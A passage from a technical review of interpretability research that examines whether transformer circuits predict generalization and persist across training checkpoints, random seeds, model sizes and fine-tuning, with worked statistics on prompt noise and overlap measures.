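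In a third test, asking two larger models to reason step by step about sports made them more accurate and their circuits more stable. Asking for reasoning changes the prompt, so the test can't show that stability caused the gain in accuracy. The subtasks were also five random groups of questions. As Sun acknowledges, the comparison therefore measures sampling variation, and longer answers might reduce that variation simply by providing more tokens to average over.

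### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested whether circuits could predict which image classifiers would cope best with an unfamiliar style of picture ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). They extracted a circuit for every class in every style, then measured the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another. With $c$ classes, the circuit alignment score is

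$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}.$$

The score is high if the model uses much the same circuit for dogs in photographs and cartoons, and a different one for horses. If the average similarity is 0.8 within classes and 0.3 between them, the score is 0.5.

They tested 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three regularization settings. They trained each classifier on all but one of the styles and computed its score from those training styles alone. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy on the remaining style.

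| Benchmark | CAS | Accuracy on held-out images in the training styles | Similarity of activations (CKA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Office-Home | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Neither architecture nor training method explains the result by itself. The most obvious common cause would be that some architectures are better at everything, but the correlation was 0.91–0.95 among classifiers with the same architecture. It was 0.89–0.96 among those with the same training method.

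Accuracy on familiar styles can't fully explain the correlation either. CAS correlates with performance on a new style more strongly than that accuracy does, which would be unlikely if accuracy were the only link between CAS and that performance. But accuracy on familiar styles may be a noisy measure of a classifier's overall quality, and Banerjee and colleagues compared the predictors one at a time instead of combining them in one model.

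They also prove that rankings by CAS become reliable as the number of sampled styles, $M$, grows. If two classifiers' scores differ by $m$ on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across styles, the chance of ranking them wrongly is at most $\sigma^2/(Mm^2)$. With three styles and $m = \sigma$, that bound is 33%. The theorem covers only the ranking by CAS. They assume that this ranking matches the ranking by accuracy, which they checked empirically but did not prove.

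None of these experiments changed a circuit to see whether accuracy would change too. In one, Banerjee and colleagues gradually shifted images from paintings to photographs, retrained the classifiers and saw the score fall steadily. This shows that the score responds to a change of style, but not that the circuit makes a classifier robust.

### Instructions and examples

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did try to repair failures by changing activations. They compared prompts that describe a task ("The antonym of push is") with prompts that give examples of it ("narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:"). In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same antonym questions varied by a factor of four between prompts.

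Yang and colleagues looked for "lexical task heads", which are attention heads whose output, when converted directly into words, names the task. On antonym prompts, for example, some heads produce "opposite" or "reverse". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to both styles of prompt, over 17 tasks. The criterion was generous, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words was on a prepared list for at least 10% of prompts.

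Prompts that led to right answers activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt usually did the same. As with arithmetic, clearer prompts might cause both the right answers and the greater activation in these heads, so Yang and colleagues patched the heads.

They first took the heads' average activations from informative prompts and inserted them into prompts with no task, such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activations came from instructions or from examples. Activations of the same heads from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have the same effect, so the benefit depends on the information the heads carry and not just on activating them. The benefit ranged from about 10% to 90% of task performance, depending on the task.

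They then patched scaled-up average activations from successful prompts into prompts the model had got wrong, which corrected some of the answers. This is the most direct evidence that activating shared components more strongly can restore an ability, because it changes those components on failed prompts. But the patch also adds information about what the task is. The result shows that a strong enough signal can fix some of these prompts, but not that they failed because the signal was weak.

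Some failures may come from a competing task instead. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" rather than the manufacturer, "Dodge". The Hwasong-6 example fits both "who makes it" and "which country is it from". Ambiguous prompts like this weakened the heads for the manufacturer task and strengthened those for the country task.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about shared heads. They selected heads by how much their activations raised the probability of the right answer on an uninformative prompt. In the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 4 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also in the top 20 for examples.

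The two results are compatible because the studies selected different heads. Yang and colleagues confirmed that their heads barely overlap with those that Davidson and colleagues' method finds for examples. Both studies identified heads from prompts that the model answered correctly, so where the heads differ between styles, the ability transfers but part of the circuit doesn't. A researcher who had patched only example prompts would have missed most of the top heads for instructions.

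### Can a component predict an ability without producing it?

Intervening on a circuit before using it as a predictor seems to improve the prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used patching to locate the variables a model computes on familiar prompts, such as whether a price lies within a given range. To predict whether the model would be right on a new prompt, they copied the variable's value from that prompt into several prompts the model was known to solve. If the outputs changed to match the new prompt's answer, they predicted success.

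On unfamiliar prompts, this method's predictions separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of earlier methods, by an average of 13.84% across five tasks. Probes that ignored which features affect the output did worse. This suggests that causally relevant features are better predictors, though other features may also predict well.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that some predictors of a model's behaviour worked against that behaviour. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was consistent with two rules, one that requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and one that also requires proper nesting. How a model classifies a string such as ")(" shows which rule it has learned, because the string satisfies only the first.

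Some attention heads tracked nesting on ordinary strings, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on strings that revealed which rule they used. Knowing whether a model had these heads improved predictions of its behavior even after accounting for its training settings. But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule rather than supporting it. The heads were therefore a sign that a model represented nesting, not the mechanism it used to apply the rule.

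A correlation with accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a circuit performs a task. Ablation on familiar prompts is also limited evidence, because the effects of disabling a head on ordinary strings correlated only weakly with the effects on the revealing ones.

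## Do circuits persist across checkpoints, random seeds and model sizes?

A patching result comes from one set of weights, but researchers usually hope it also holds for others, such as a later checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), a model trained from another random seed, or a larger model. "The IOI circuit persists" can mean three things. The same heads may perform the same steps, so that head 6 in layer 4 copies the name in both models. Both models may have heads of the same kind, such as name movers, but in different places. Or they may share only the algorithm, which is to detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. The algorithm could persist even if an MLP block replaced the heads in one of these steps.

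### Matching heads between models

Head numbers are comparable between checkpoints of one training run, but not between runs with different initial weights. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 in a layer would leave the model's output unchanged, and training doesn't favour either order. If two models had identical mechanisms and 16 heads per layer, a given head would have the same number in both only one time in 16.

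Researchers therefore match heads by function. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used a separate test for each kind of head. To find name movers, they took the model's representation of a name after the first MLP block and passed it through a head's output weights, as if the head attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of names that then appear among the head's five highest logits. A head with a high score counts as a name mover regardless of its position in the model.

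### Different heads, same steps

Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia, an open family whose models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and each have 154 public checkpoints. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to find circuits for four tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and gendered pronouns. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

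The same kinds of head appeared at about the same time in most model sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads kept their roles less reliably. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost that behaviour late in training, just as head 0 in layer 11 showed more of it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. These changes can't be due to an unlucky sample of prompts, because the copy and successor scores are calculated from the heads' weights and a list of words, not by patching.

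To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided IOI into three steps. Name movers and copy-suppression heads act on the logits, S-inhibition heads act on the name movers, and induction and duplicate-token heads act on the S-inhibition heads. For each step, they used path patching to compute

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected kinds of head}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could act on that step}}.$$

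For example, if ablating all earlier heads changes the logit difference by 2.0 through the name movers, and ablating the S-inhibition heads alone changes it by 1.2, the share is 60%. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act on the logits. They stayed level while individual heads came and went, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.)

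This is good evidence that the kinds of head persist. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the whole algorithm does, since a share of 50% leaves half of a step to unclassified heads, and what those heads do could change without affecting the share. The criterion for the earliest step was also loose, since a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score and an attention pattern that looked right. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may behave differently.

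They also compared which components made up each circuit at different checkpoints. Larger models had more stable circuits, and the circuit for gendered pronouns changed considerably even late in training. These comparisons are harder to interpret than the head scores because they depend on patching estimates from only 70 prompts each for IOI and pronouns, and 200 each for the other two tasks.

### Subtracting the prompt noise

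In the bootstrap experiment by Méloux and colleagues, resampling the prompts without changing the model reduced the overlap between GPT-2 small's IOI circuits to 0.67. An overlap of 0.67 between two checkpoints could therefore occur even if training did not change the circuit between them.

A researcher can measure this noise by finding several circuits at each checkpoint, each from a new draw of prompts. Suppose that, with five draws at each of two checkpoints, the mean Jaccard index is 0.70 between circuits from the same checkpoint and 0.50 between circuits from different ones. Training can then explain only the drop from 0.70 to 0.50, because redrawing the prompts already lowers the index from 1 to 0.70. To test whether the remaining difference could be chance, the researcher can split the ten circuits into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and count how often the gap is at least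 as large as the observed one.

When comparing a single head's effect at two checkpoints, it is better to use the same prompts at both, as when comparing two heads. Suppose a head's mean effect falls from 1.0 to 0.8 logits, with 70 prompts at each checkpoint and a standard deviation of 1.0 between prompts. If the two sets of prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.17, so the fall is unremarkable. If the prompts are the same and the effects have a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints, the standard error is 0.08, and the fall is about 2.6 standard errors.

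With many seeds, the researcher can subtract the noise directly. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the measured mean effect between models, $\sigma^2$ the variance between prompts within a model, and $n$ the number of prompts. If each model has its own independent prompts, the variance that really comes from the models is about

$$\hat\tau^2 = s^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose the combined effect of the name movers has a standard deviation of 0.15 logits across ten seeds. With 100 prompts per seed and a standard deviation of 1.0 between prompts, the noise from sampling prompts, $\sigma^2/n$, is 0.010, or 44% of the total variance of 0.0225. If all the seeds share the same prompts, subtracting $\sigma^2/n$ from the total removes too much, because some of the variation between prompts affects every model equally and cancels. If the prompts come from a few templates, $\sigma^2/n$ underestimates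 the noise, because prompts from the same template give correlated results, and 1,500 of them can count as only 49 independent ones.

### An agreement circuit that formed early and then shrank

Some circuit changes during training are far too large to be prompt noise. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. The model was right on 99% of sentence pairs by step 2,000 of 143,000 and on 95% at the end, but the circuit behind this behaviour changed a great deal in between.

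The researchers ranked the MLP neurons at the subject noun with relevance patching. They then estimated how many of the top neurons were needed to reach 50% on both necessity (the loss when averages replace the activations) and sufficiency (the shift when activations from the opposite sentence replace them). They scored each attention head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Neurons needed | Head 7 in layer 15 | Head 7 in layer 13 |
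|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | Below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

Patching the model at step 2,000 would have identified a head that hardly matters by the end of training, even though the model's accuracy barely changed. The neurons were more stable, and 18 of the 21 needed at step 18,000 were still in the final set. Path patching showed that the most important neurons affected the output mainly through the head in layer 15 early on and mainly through the one in layer 13 later.

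The fall from 555 neurons to a few dozen is clear, but the differences between 21, 41 and 31 may not mean much. The researchers tested only circuit sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the number of neurons rose again at the last checkpoint. They also counted only neurons at the subject, so the count could have fallen partly because other positions contributed more.

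### Why did reuse fall in OLMo-2-1B?

Li and Subramani seem to have found the opposite trend. In the language model OLMo-2-1B, reuse (the share of a single-prompt circuit that recurs across prompts) peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining, then declined. Pythia models reach 32 billion tokens at about step 15,000, when the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B was close to its smallest. If a mechanism becomes concentrated in fewer components, we might expect circuits for different prompts to become more alike.

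Li and Subramani's way of measuring reuse may explain this, because they keep a fixed share of the model's components for every prompt, however few matter. Suppose each circuit has 20 components. Early in training, the same 20 matter on every prompt, so reuse is 100%. Later, only eight of them matter, and the other 12 places go to components with scores near zero, which differ from prompt to prompt. Reuse could then fall towards 40% even though the mechanism is just as consistent. I don't know of a test of this, but repeating the analysis with circuits of a fixed faithfulness instead of a fixed size would test it.

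A more basic problem is that OLMo-2-1B's accuracy was around chance for most of training, which Li and Subramani say makes it hard to interpret how much the circuits matter. When a model can't do a task, its "circuit" for the task may just be whatever parts of the model move the logits in general, and these could well be similar for every prompt. The decline in reuse is therefore weak evidence that any task's mechanism became less consistent.

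### What the PolyPythias runs make possible

Comparing seeds requires a complete training run for each one. The original *Pythia* (2023) release had one run per size, because training 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. Researchers can now compare ten versions of the same model at matching points in training. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches, so a difference between two seeds could come from either.

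Most seeds of a given size reached similar accuracy but often disagreed on individual questions. On multiple-choice tests, Cohen's kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. It is therefore worth checking that the models give the same answers to the prompts before comparing their circuits.

PolyPythias also includes "weight-seed" checkpoints, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, despite their name, these checkpoints all have the same initial weights and data order. They differ from the original Pythia-160M because the optimiser retained a first gradient that depends on the seed. Finding the same circuits across them would therefore not show that circuits survive a new initialization. The researchers had to retrain Pythia-160M with independent initial weights.

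Even repeating a training run doesn't reproduce the model. The same study measured how easily a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated training data, which happens more easily when the models are closely related. By this measure, a rerun of Pythia-160M with the same version of the training software was only about as close to the original as a model trained from the same initial weights but with the data in a different order.

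### Ten seeds of the agreement circuit

Most work on PolyPythias compares outputs or internal representations, not circuits. For example, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares the models' predictions. The best comparison of circuits is *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which repeated its agreement analysis on ten seeds of Pythia-410M.

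At the end of training, no two seeds had the same leading head, but all ten leading heads were in the last eight of the model's 24 layers. If their layers were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 59,049. Their average depth was 83%, close to the 81% in Pythia-1B. The kind of head and its rough location therefore seem to persist across seeds. Its importance varied much more. The leading head scored 88% in one seed and 32% in another, so "one head carries the subject's number" describes some seeds well but not others. In six of the ten seeds, the leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

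In eight of the seeds, the number of neurons needed fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end, although in two of these it had been lower partway through. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4, which van der Wal and colleagues had already identified as outliers because their training loss suddenly spiked. In seed 3, 30 different neurons replaced the 12 found at step 50,000, but the model's agreement behaviour stayed intact. This is a particularly clear case of a model keeping a behaviour while losing the components that a researcher would have reported. In seed 4, the number rose from 35 to 255, with only one neuron in both sets, and the model lost much of its ability and had to relearn it.

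### Comparing attention patterns across seeds

Two other studies compared heads by where they attend. In one, Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding token, using sentences from English stories and nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. Such heads emerged at around step 1,000 in every size, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's attention. The heads' positions varied more than the timing of their emergence. Attention also peaked higher in larger models, perhaps partly because they have more heads, which raises the expected maximum.

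Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained their own models, with 50 seeds for each small architecture and five for each version of GPT-2 small. They scored head $h$ by finding its closest match in the same layer of every other model:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{j}\ \bar{s}(h, j_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $j_n$ is a head in model $n$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns over a set of prompts, usually 100. A score of 1 means every other model has a head with the same pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The deeper models were generally least stable around their middle layers.

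The formula always returns the best match, even if there is no good one, and several heads can share the same match, so a head with a common pattern will score well by chance. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the middle layers are the least similar to other heads in their layer, so the dip may partly reflect fewer accidental matches. Comparing each score with the head's best match inside its own model would help separate the two explanations.

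The scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so two seeds may look alike on short prompts and different on long ones. Switching to AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models with almost no change in performance. But these results don't show whether the matched heads do the same job in a circuit, because a head's attention pattern doesn't reveal what it writes to the residual stream.

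### Larger models and other families

The three IOI steps appeared in every Pythia size that learned the task, with small differences. For instance, the circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, unlike the circuits in the larger models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) likewise found that heads which may help resolve ambiguous words developed similarly in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M.

Circuits in larger models also had more components. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. The range studied includes only six Pythia sizes, and a correlation across six points has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the Greater-Than result is convincing by itself. Tigges and colleagues suggest that larger models spread each role over more heads. If so, a single name mover in a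 small model may correspond to several in a large one.

The same kind of attention head can have opposite effects in different model families. On IOI, copy suppression lowers the logit of the right name in GPT-2 small, but in the Pythia models it lowers the logit of the wrong name, which helps with the task. By the time the Pythia heads act, the model already strongly predicts both names, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often.

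All the Pythia sizes share their data and most of their training recipe, which could explain much of their similarity. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested two patching-based methods on a much wider range of models, 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods try to make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, without examples in the prompt. One method adds a function vector to the residual stream at one layer. This vector is the sum of the average activations of the heads that matter most in a patching experiment. The other method replaces the residual stream at one layer with a task vector, which is the whole residual stream from a prompt with examples.

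The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which each method recovered a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

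These figures are, if anything, too high. Each function-vector test used 50 word pairs, which gives a standard error of 7 percentage points at 50% accuracy. The "best settings" row reports the highest score across many layers, strengths and numbers of heads, so some of those high scores will be due to chance. The failures are more convincing because they remained after that search.

Function vectors rely on the assumption that a few heads are enough for a task. In GPT-J, one of the models in the original work, performance mostly leveled off after ten heads. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for capital cities had no useful effect with fewer than 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads. Translation from English also tended to need more heads than other tasks.

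A failed vector doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant heads, since the activations may not work outside their usual context. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural feature that predicted the failures, such as the number of layers or the type of attention, and found no clear pattern. The models also differed in training data and optimisation, so nobody yet knows which differences matter. For now, a researcher who wants to use a patching result in another model family has to repeat the patching there, and should check how many heads the task needs rather than assume it needs only a few.

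## Do circuits persist through fine-tuning?

Much of the research on circuits uses base models such as GPT-2 small, which have only learned to predict text. Most people use models that have had further training, called fine-tuning or post-training, on data such as conversations or maths problems. A fine-tuned model keeps its base model's architecture and starts from its weights, so a researcher can run the base model's circuit in it without first working out which heads correspond.

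### Patching between two models

The shared starting point also makes it possible to patch between models. Ordinary patching runs one model on two prompts, whereas cross-model patching runs two models on the same prompt and copies an activation from one into the other. Let $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ be the scores of the base model and the fine-tuned model, and let $Y_{0\leftarrow 1}$ be the base model's score after it receives a component's activation from the fine-tuned model. The component then transfers

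$$\text{share} = \frac{Y_{0\leftarrow 1} - Y_0}{Y_1 - Y_0}$$

of the difference between the models. If the models score 1.0 and 3.0, and the patch raises the base model's score to 2.5, the share is 75%.

This method needs no corrupted prompt, which removes one arbitrary choice and should make it easier to use on natural text. But it detects only components whose output has changed, so a head that is essential to the task and works identically in both models gets a share of zero. A high share also doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the component itself, because the component's activation depends on its input from earlier layers.

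### The same heads for tracking objects

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching to study how models keep track of objects. The prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", then ask what one of the boxes contains. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82% of the time, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes.

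Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 prompts to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B, counting a head separately for each position where it is active. Some of these heads find the right object's position in the list, a few pass that position to the end of the prompt, and 40 "value fetchers" use it to attend to the object and copy it. They then ran the same circuit in the fine-tuned models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages. They also searched for a circuit in Goat-7B from scratch and ran that one in every model.

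| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit | Accuracy, Goat-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, few added weights | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Llama-7B's circuit kept 88–97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy without any adjustment. Random circuits of the same size were right at most 1% of the time, but they are a weak baseline. Their accuracy was worse than guessing, which suggests that they no longer output objects from the list at all.

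Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism, partly by adding heads to it. Goat-7B's circuit has 175 heads, including 54 of the 72 in Llama-7B's. The evidence for added heads is weaker than the evidence for a shared circuit. Before pruning, the researchers started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat-7B, which could explain much of the size difference. Many of the extra heads also seem to have been useful before fine-tuning, since Goat-7B's circuit reached 77% in Llama-7B, 11 points more than Llama-7B's own circuit. Because each model was searched only once, we can't tell how many of the 18 heads missing from Goat-7B's circuit would also be missing if the search were repeated on Llama-7B with new prompts.

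Copying the outputs of each group of heads from the fine-tuned models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, into Llama-7B tests what fine-tuning improved. The value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and the heads that pass on the position also gave a large gain. Because the value fetchers come last, some of the gain from copying their outputs may arise in earlier steps.

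### New abilities and new edges

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) got different results in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on each of five kinds of maths problem that it initially did badly on. Accuracy rose from 18% to 81% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 93% on continuing number sequences. At the start and at each of ten later checkpoints, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges.

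The circuits stayed faithful throughout, with scores above 70% on every task and above 80% on most, but their edges and nodes changed. Wang, Hu and colleagues counted the edges that joined or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints and divided that count by the size of the initial circuit. They did the same for nodes (heads and MLP blocks). The rate of change was two to three times higher for edges than for nodes. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by reconnecting existing components.

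Some of the gap between edges and nodes is inevitable. By my count, Pythia-1.4B has roughly 230,000 edges but only about 400 heads and MLP blocks. A circuit with more than 11,000 edges probably includes most of these components already, so few new ones can be added. Also, if a head has 30 edges in the circuit and ten are replaced, it still counts as the same node.

The edge changes seem to contain information about where the model learns. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with extra trainable weights in the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on sequences reached 92%, compared with 82% when they chose the five layers at random. With more trainable weights overall, the gap narrowed, with accuracies of 95% and 92%.

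Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast with Prakash and colleagues to the choice of tasks. Llama-7B could already track objects, so fine-tuning could strengthen a working mechanism. Pythia-1.4B got 84% of the sequences wrong, so it may have had no such mechanism to strengthen. Its early circuit can still be faithful to the model's mostly wrong answers, but such a circuit isn't an earlier version of the mechanism that later produces the right ones.

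This explanation is plausible, but one study also fine-tuned models on unrelated data, while the other fine-tuned them on the test task itself. The studies also measured persistence differently. Prakash and colleagues kept or removed whole heads, so they would not have noticed new connections among the heads they kept. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible even if the difference in tasks doesn't matter.

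The maths tasks could test the explanation that circuits change most where the model starts out worst. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B was right on 47% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 100, but on only 10% with numbers up to 500. If this explanation is right, the edges should change more for the larger numbers. It would also help to run each initial circuit in the fine-tuned model, because finding many changed edges doesn't show that the old ones have stopped working.

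Evidence from other models is also mixed. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that name a task are largely the same in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with similar causal effects. On most tasks, the tuned models had more of these heads. The extra heads could be new, or they could be weak ones that fine-tuning pushed over the threshold for being counted.

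*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that training models to reason step by step produces new attention heads in their circuits. It set five to ten of a circuit's heads to zero and treated the resulting drop in performance as evidence that those heads belong to a newly acquired circuit. The drop shows that the heads matter after training. To show that their role is new, a researcher would also have to disable them in the base model and find little effect.

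### How the comparison can decide the result

Whether two models share a circuit can depend on a detail as small as how the code breaks ties. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* shows this with transformers trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. The models learned first from correct examples (supervised training) and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and gets rewarded for good ones.

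The study mainly compared two models after reinforcement learning, an ordinary one and one with 75% of its weights held at zero. It ranked each model's 1,024 heads by the number of circuit connections that pass through them. The two top-ten lists had a mean Jaccard index of 0.67, but this is not strong evidence of a shared circuit. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the code broke ties by head number, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the index fell to 0.03.

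The study also compared groups of connections, for which the index was 0.16. That is significantly higher than the 0.13 expected by chance if groups are drawn uniformly ($p = 0.04$), but not significantly higher than the 0.155 expected if high-scoring groups are drawn more often ($p = 0.32$).

The overlap of 0.16 is still far below the 0.78–0.80 for repeated extractions from one checkpoint, so the method's own instability can't explain most of the gap. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different training seeds and different versions of the extraction code. The low overlap is also weak evidence about fine-tuning, because the two models were trained separately and could use the same mechanism in differently numbered heads.

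The results on reinforcement learning itself are only suggestive. In two settings, it raised accuracy on proofs that combine several rules from 44% to 68% and from 47% to 78%. In these models, 34% and 16% of the components in the circuits for combined rules were absent from the circuits for the single rules, compared with at most 5% in models that had started from narrower supervised training. Reinforcement learning may not have created these components, because models with only supervised training had such components too. On one task, removing them lowered those models' accuracy from 99.5% to zero. The researchers also switched to a different kind of normalization layer between the two stages, so either the switch or the training could have changed a circuit.

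### A change in how the model reads out what it represents

Fine-tuning can change a model's answer by changing how the model represents the text, or only how it uses that representation when it answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used cross-model patching to distinguish these possibilities in OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers released checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning.

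The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Laubrock measured their sensitivity, $d'$, which is 0 if the answers don't distinguish the two kinds of text and negative if they rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On 238 textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered $d'$ from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could separate the texts almost perfectly.

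Laubrock then swapped residual stream activations between the two checkpoints at selected positions, halfway through the network. Patching the fine-tuned model's activations for the text into the Apertus base model left its sensitivity at 0.43, but patching in those for the question and answer cue after the text lowered it to −0.42. The reverse patch raised the fine-tuned model's sensitivity from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. So by the middle of the network, the change was in how the later positions used the text.

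The fall to −0.42 corresponds to a share of 181%, so the patched model did worse than either of the models it combines. The size of such an effect is hard to interpret because combining the models may itself impair performance. To check this, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other and tested the combined model on factual statements, which both checkpoints judged about equally well. Its sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of theirs. But the models were far from chance on that task, and combining them could matter more when they can barely tell the texts apart.

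Fine-tuning changed the representation of the text as well as the readout. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations for the text carried up to 64% of the difference. Fine-tuning also improved the answers on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In OLMo 2, patching only the statement's positions at layer 12 transferred 82% of this improvement, although every later layer belonged to the base model. In Apertus, the corresponding share never exceeded 23%. Two models can therefore gain the same ability from the same kind of training while changing in different places.

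The location of the change also depended on the prompt. When the question about authorship came before the text, the positions after the text transferred the whole difference in only one of four cases, and 42–49% of it in the other three. Post-training lowered sensitivity on average across six model families and three collections of texts, but sensitivity declined with all three wordings of the prompt in only 8 of the 18 combinations of family and collection.

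### What a fair before-and-after comparison needs

Both models should process the same prompts in the same format. Chat models normally receive extra tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns. If only the fine-tuned model gets them, a difference between the circuits may come from the tokens. Laubrock therefore bases the main comparisons on a plain prompt that both models can complete. But people rarely use chat models that way, so the analysis is worth repeating with the chat format in both models. The extraction settings should match too, including the number of heads at the start of the search.

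The overlap between the two circuits then needs an upper and a lower reference point. As with pretraining checkpoints, repeated runs on one model with redrawn prompts supply the upper one. Random selections from the same candidates supply the lower one. A simple way to combine them is

$$\text{adjusted overlap} = \frac{J_{\text{between}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{repeat}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

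where each $J$ is a mean Jaccard index. For the ordinary model in the proof study, repeated extraction gave about 0.78 and random selection about 0.60. If a fine-tuned version overlapped with it by 0.70 (an invented figure), the adjusted overlap would be 0.56. The formula would be of little use for the sparse model, whose two reference points almost coincide. The proof study kept the prompts fixed when it repeated the extraction, so redrawing them would probably lower the upper reference point.

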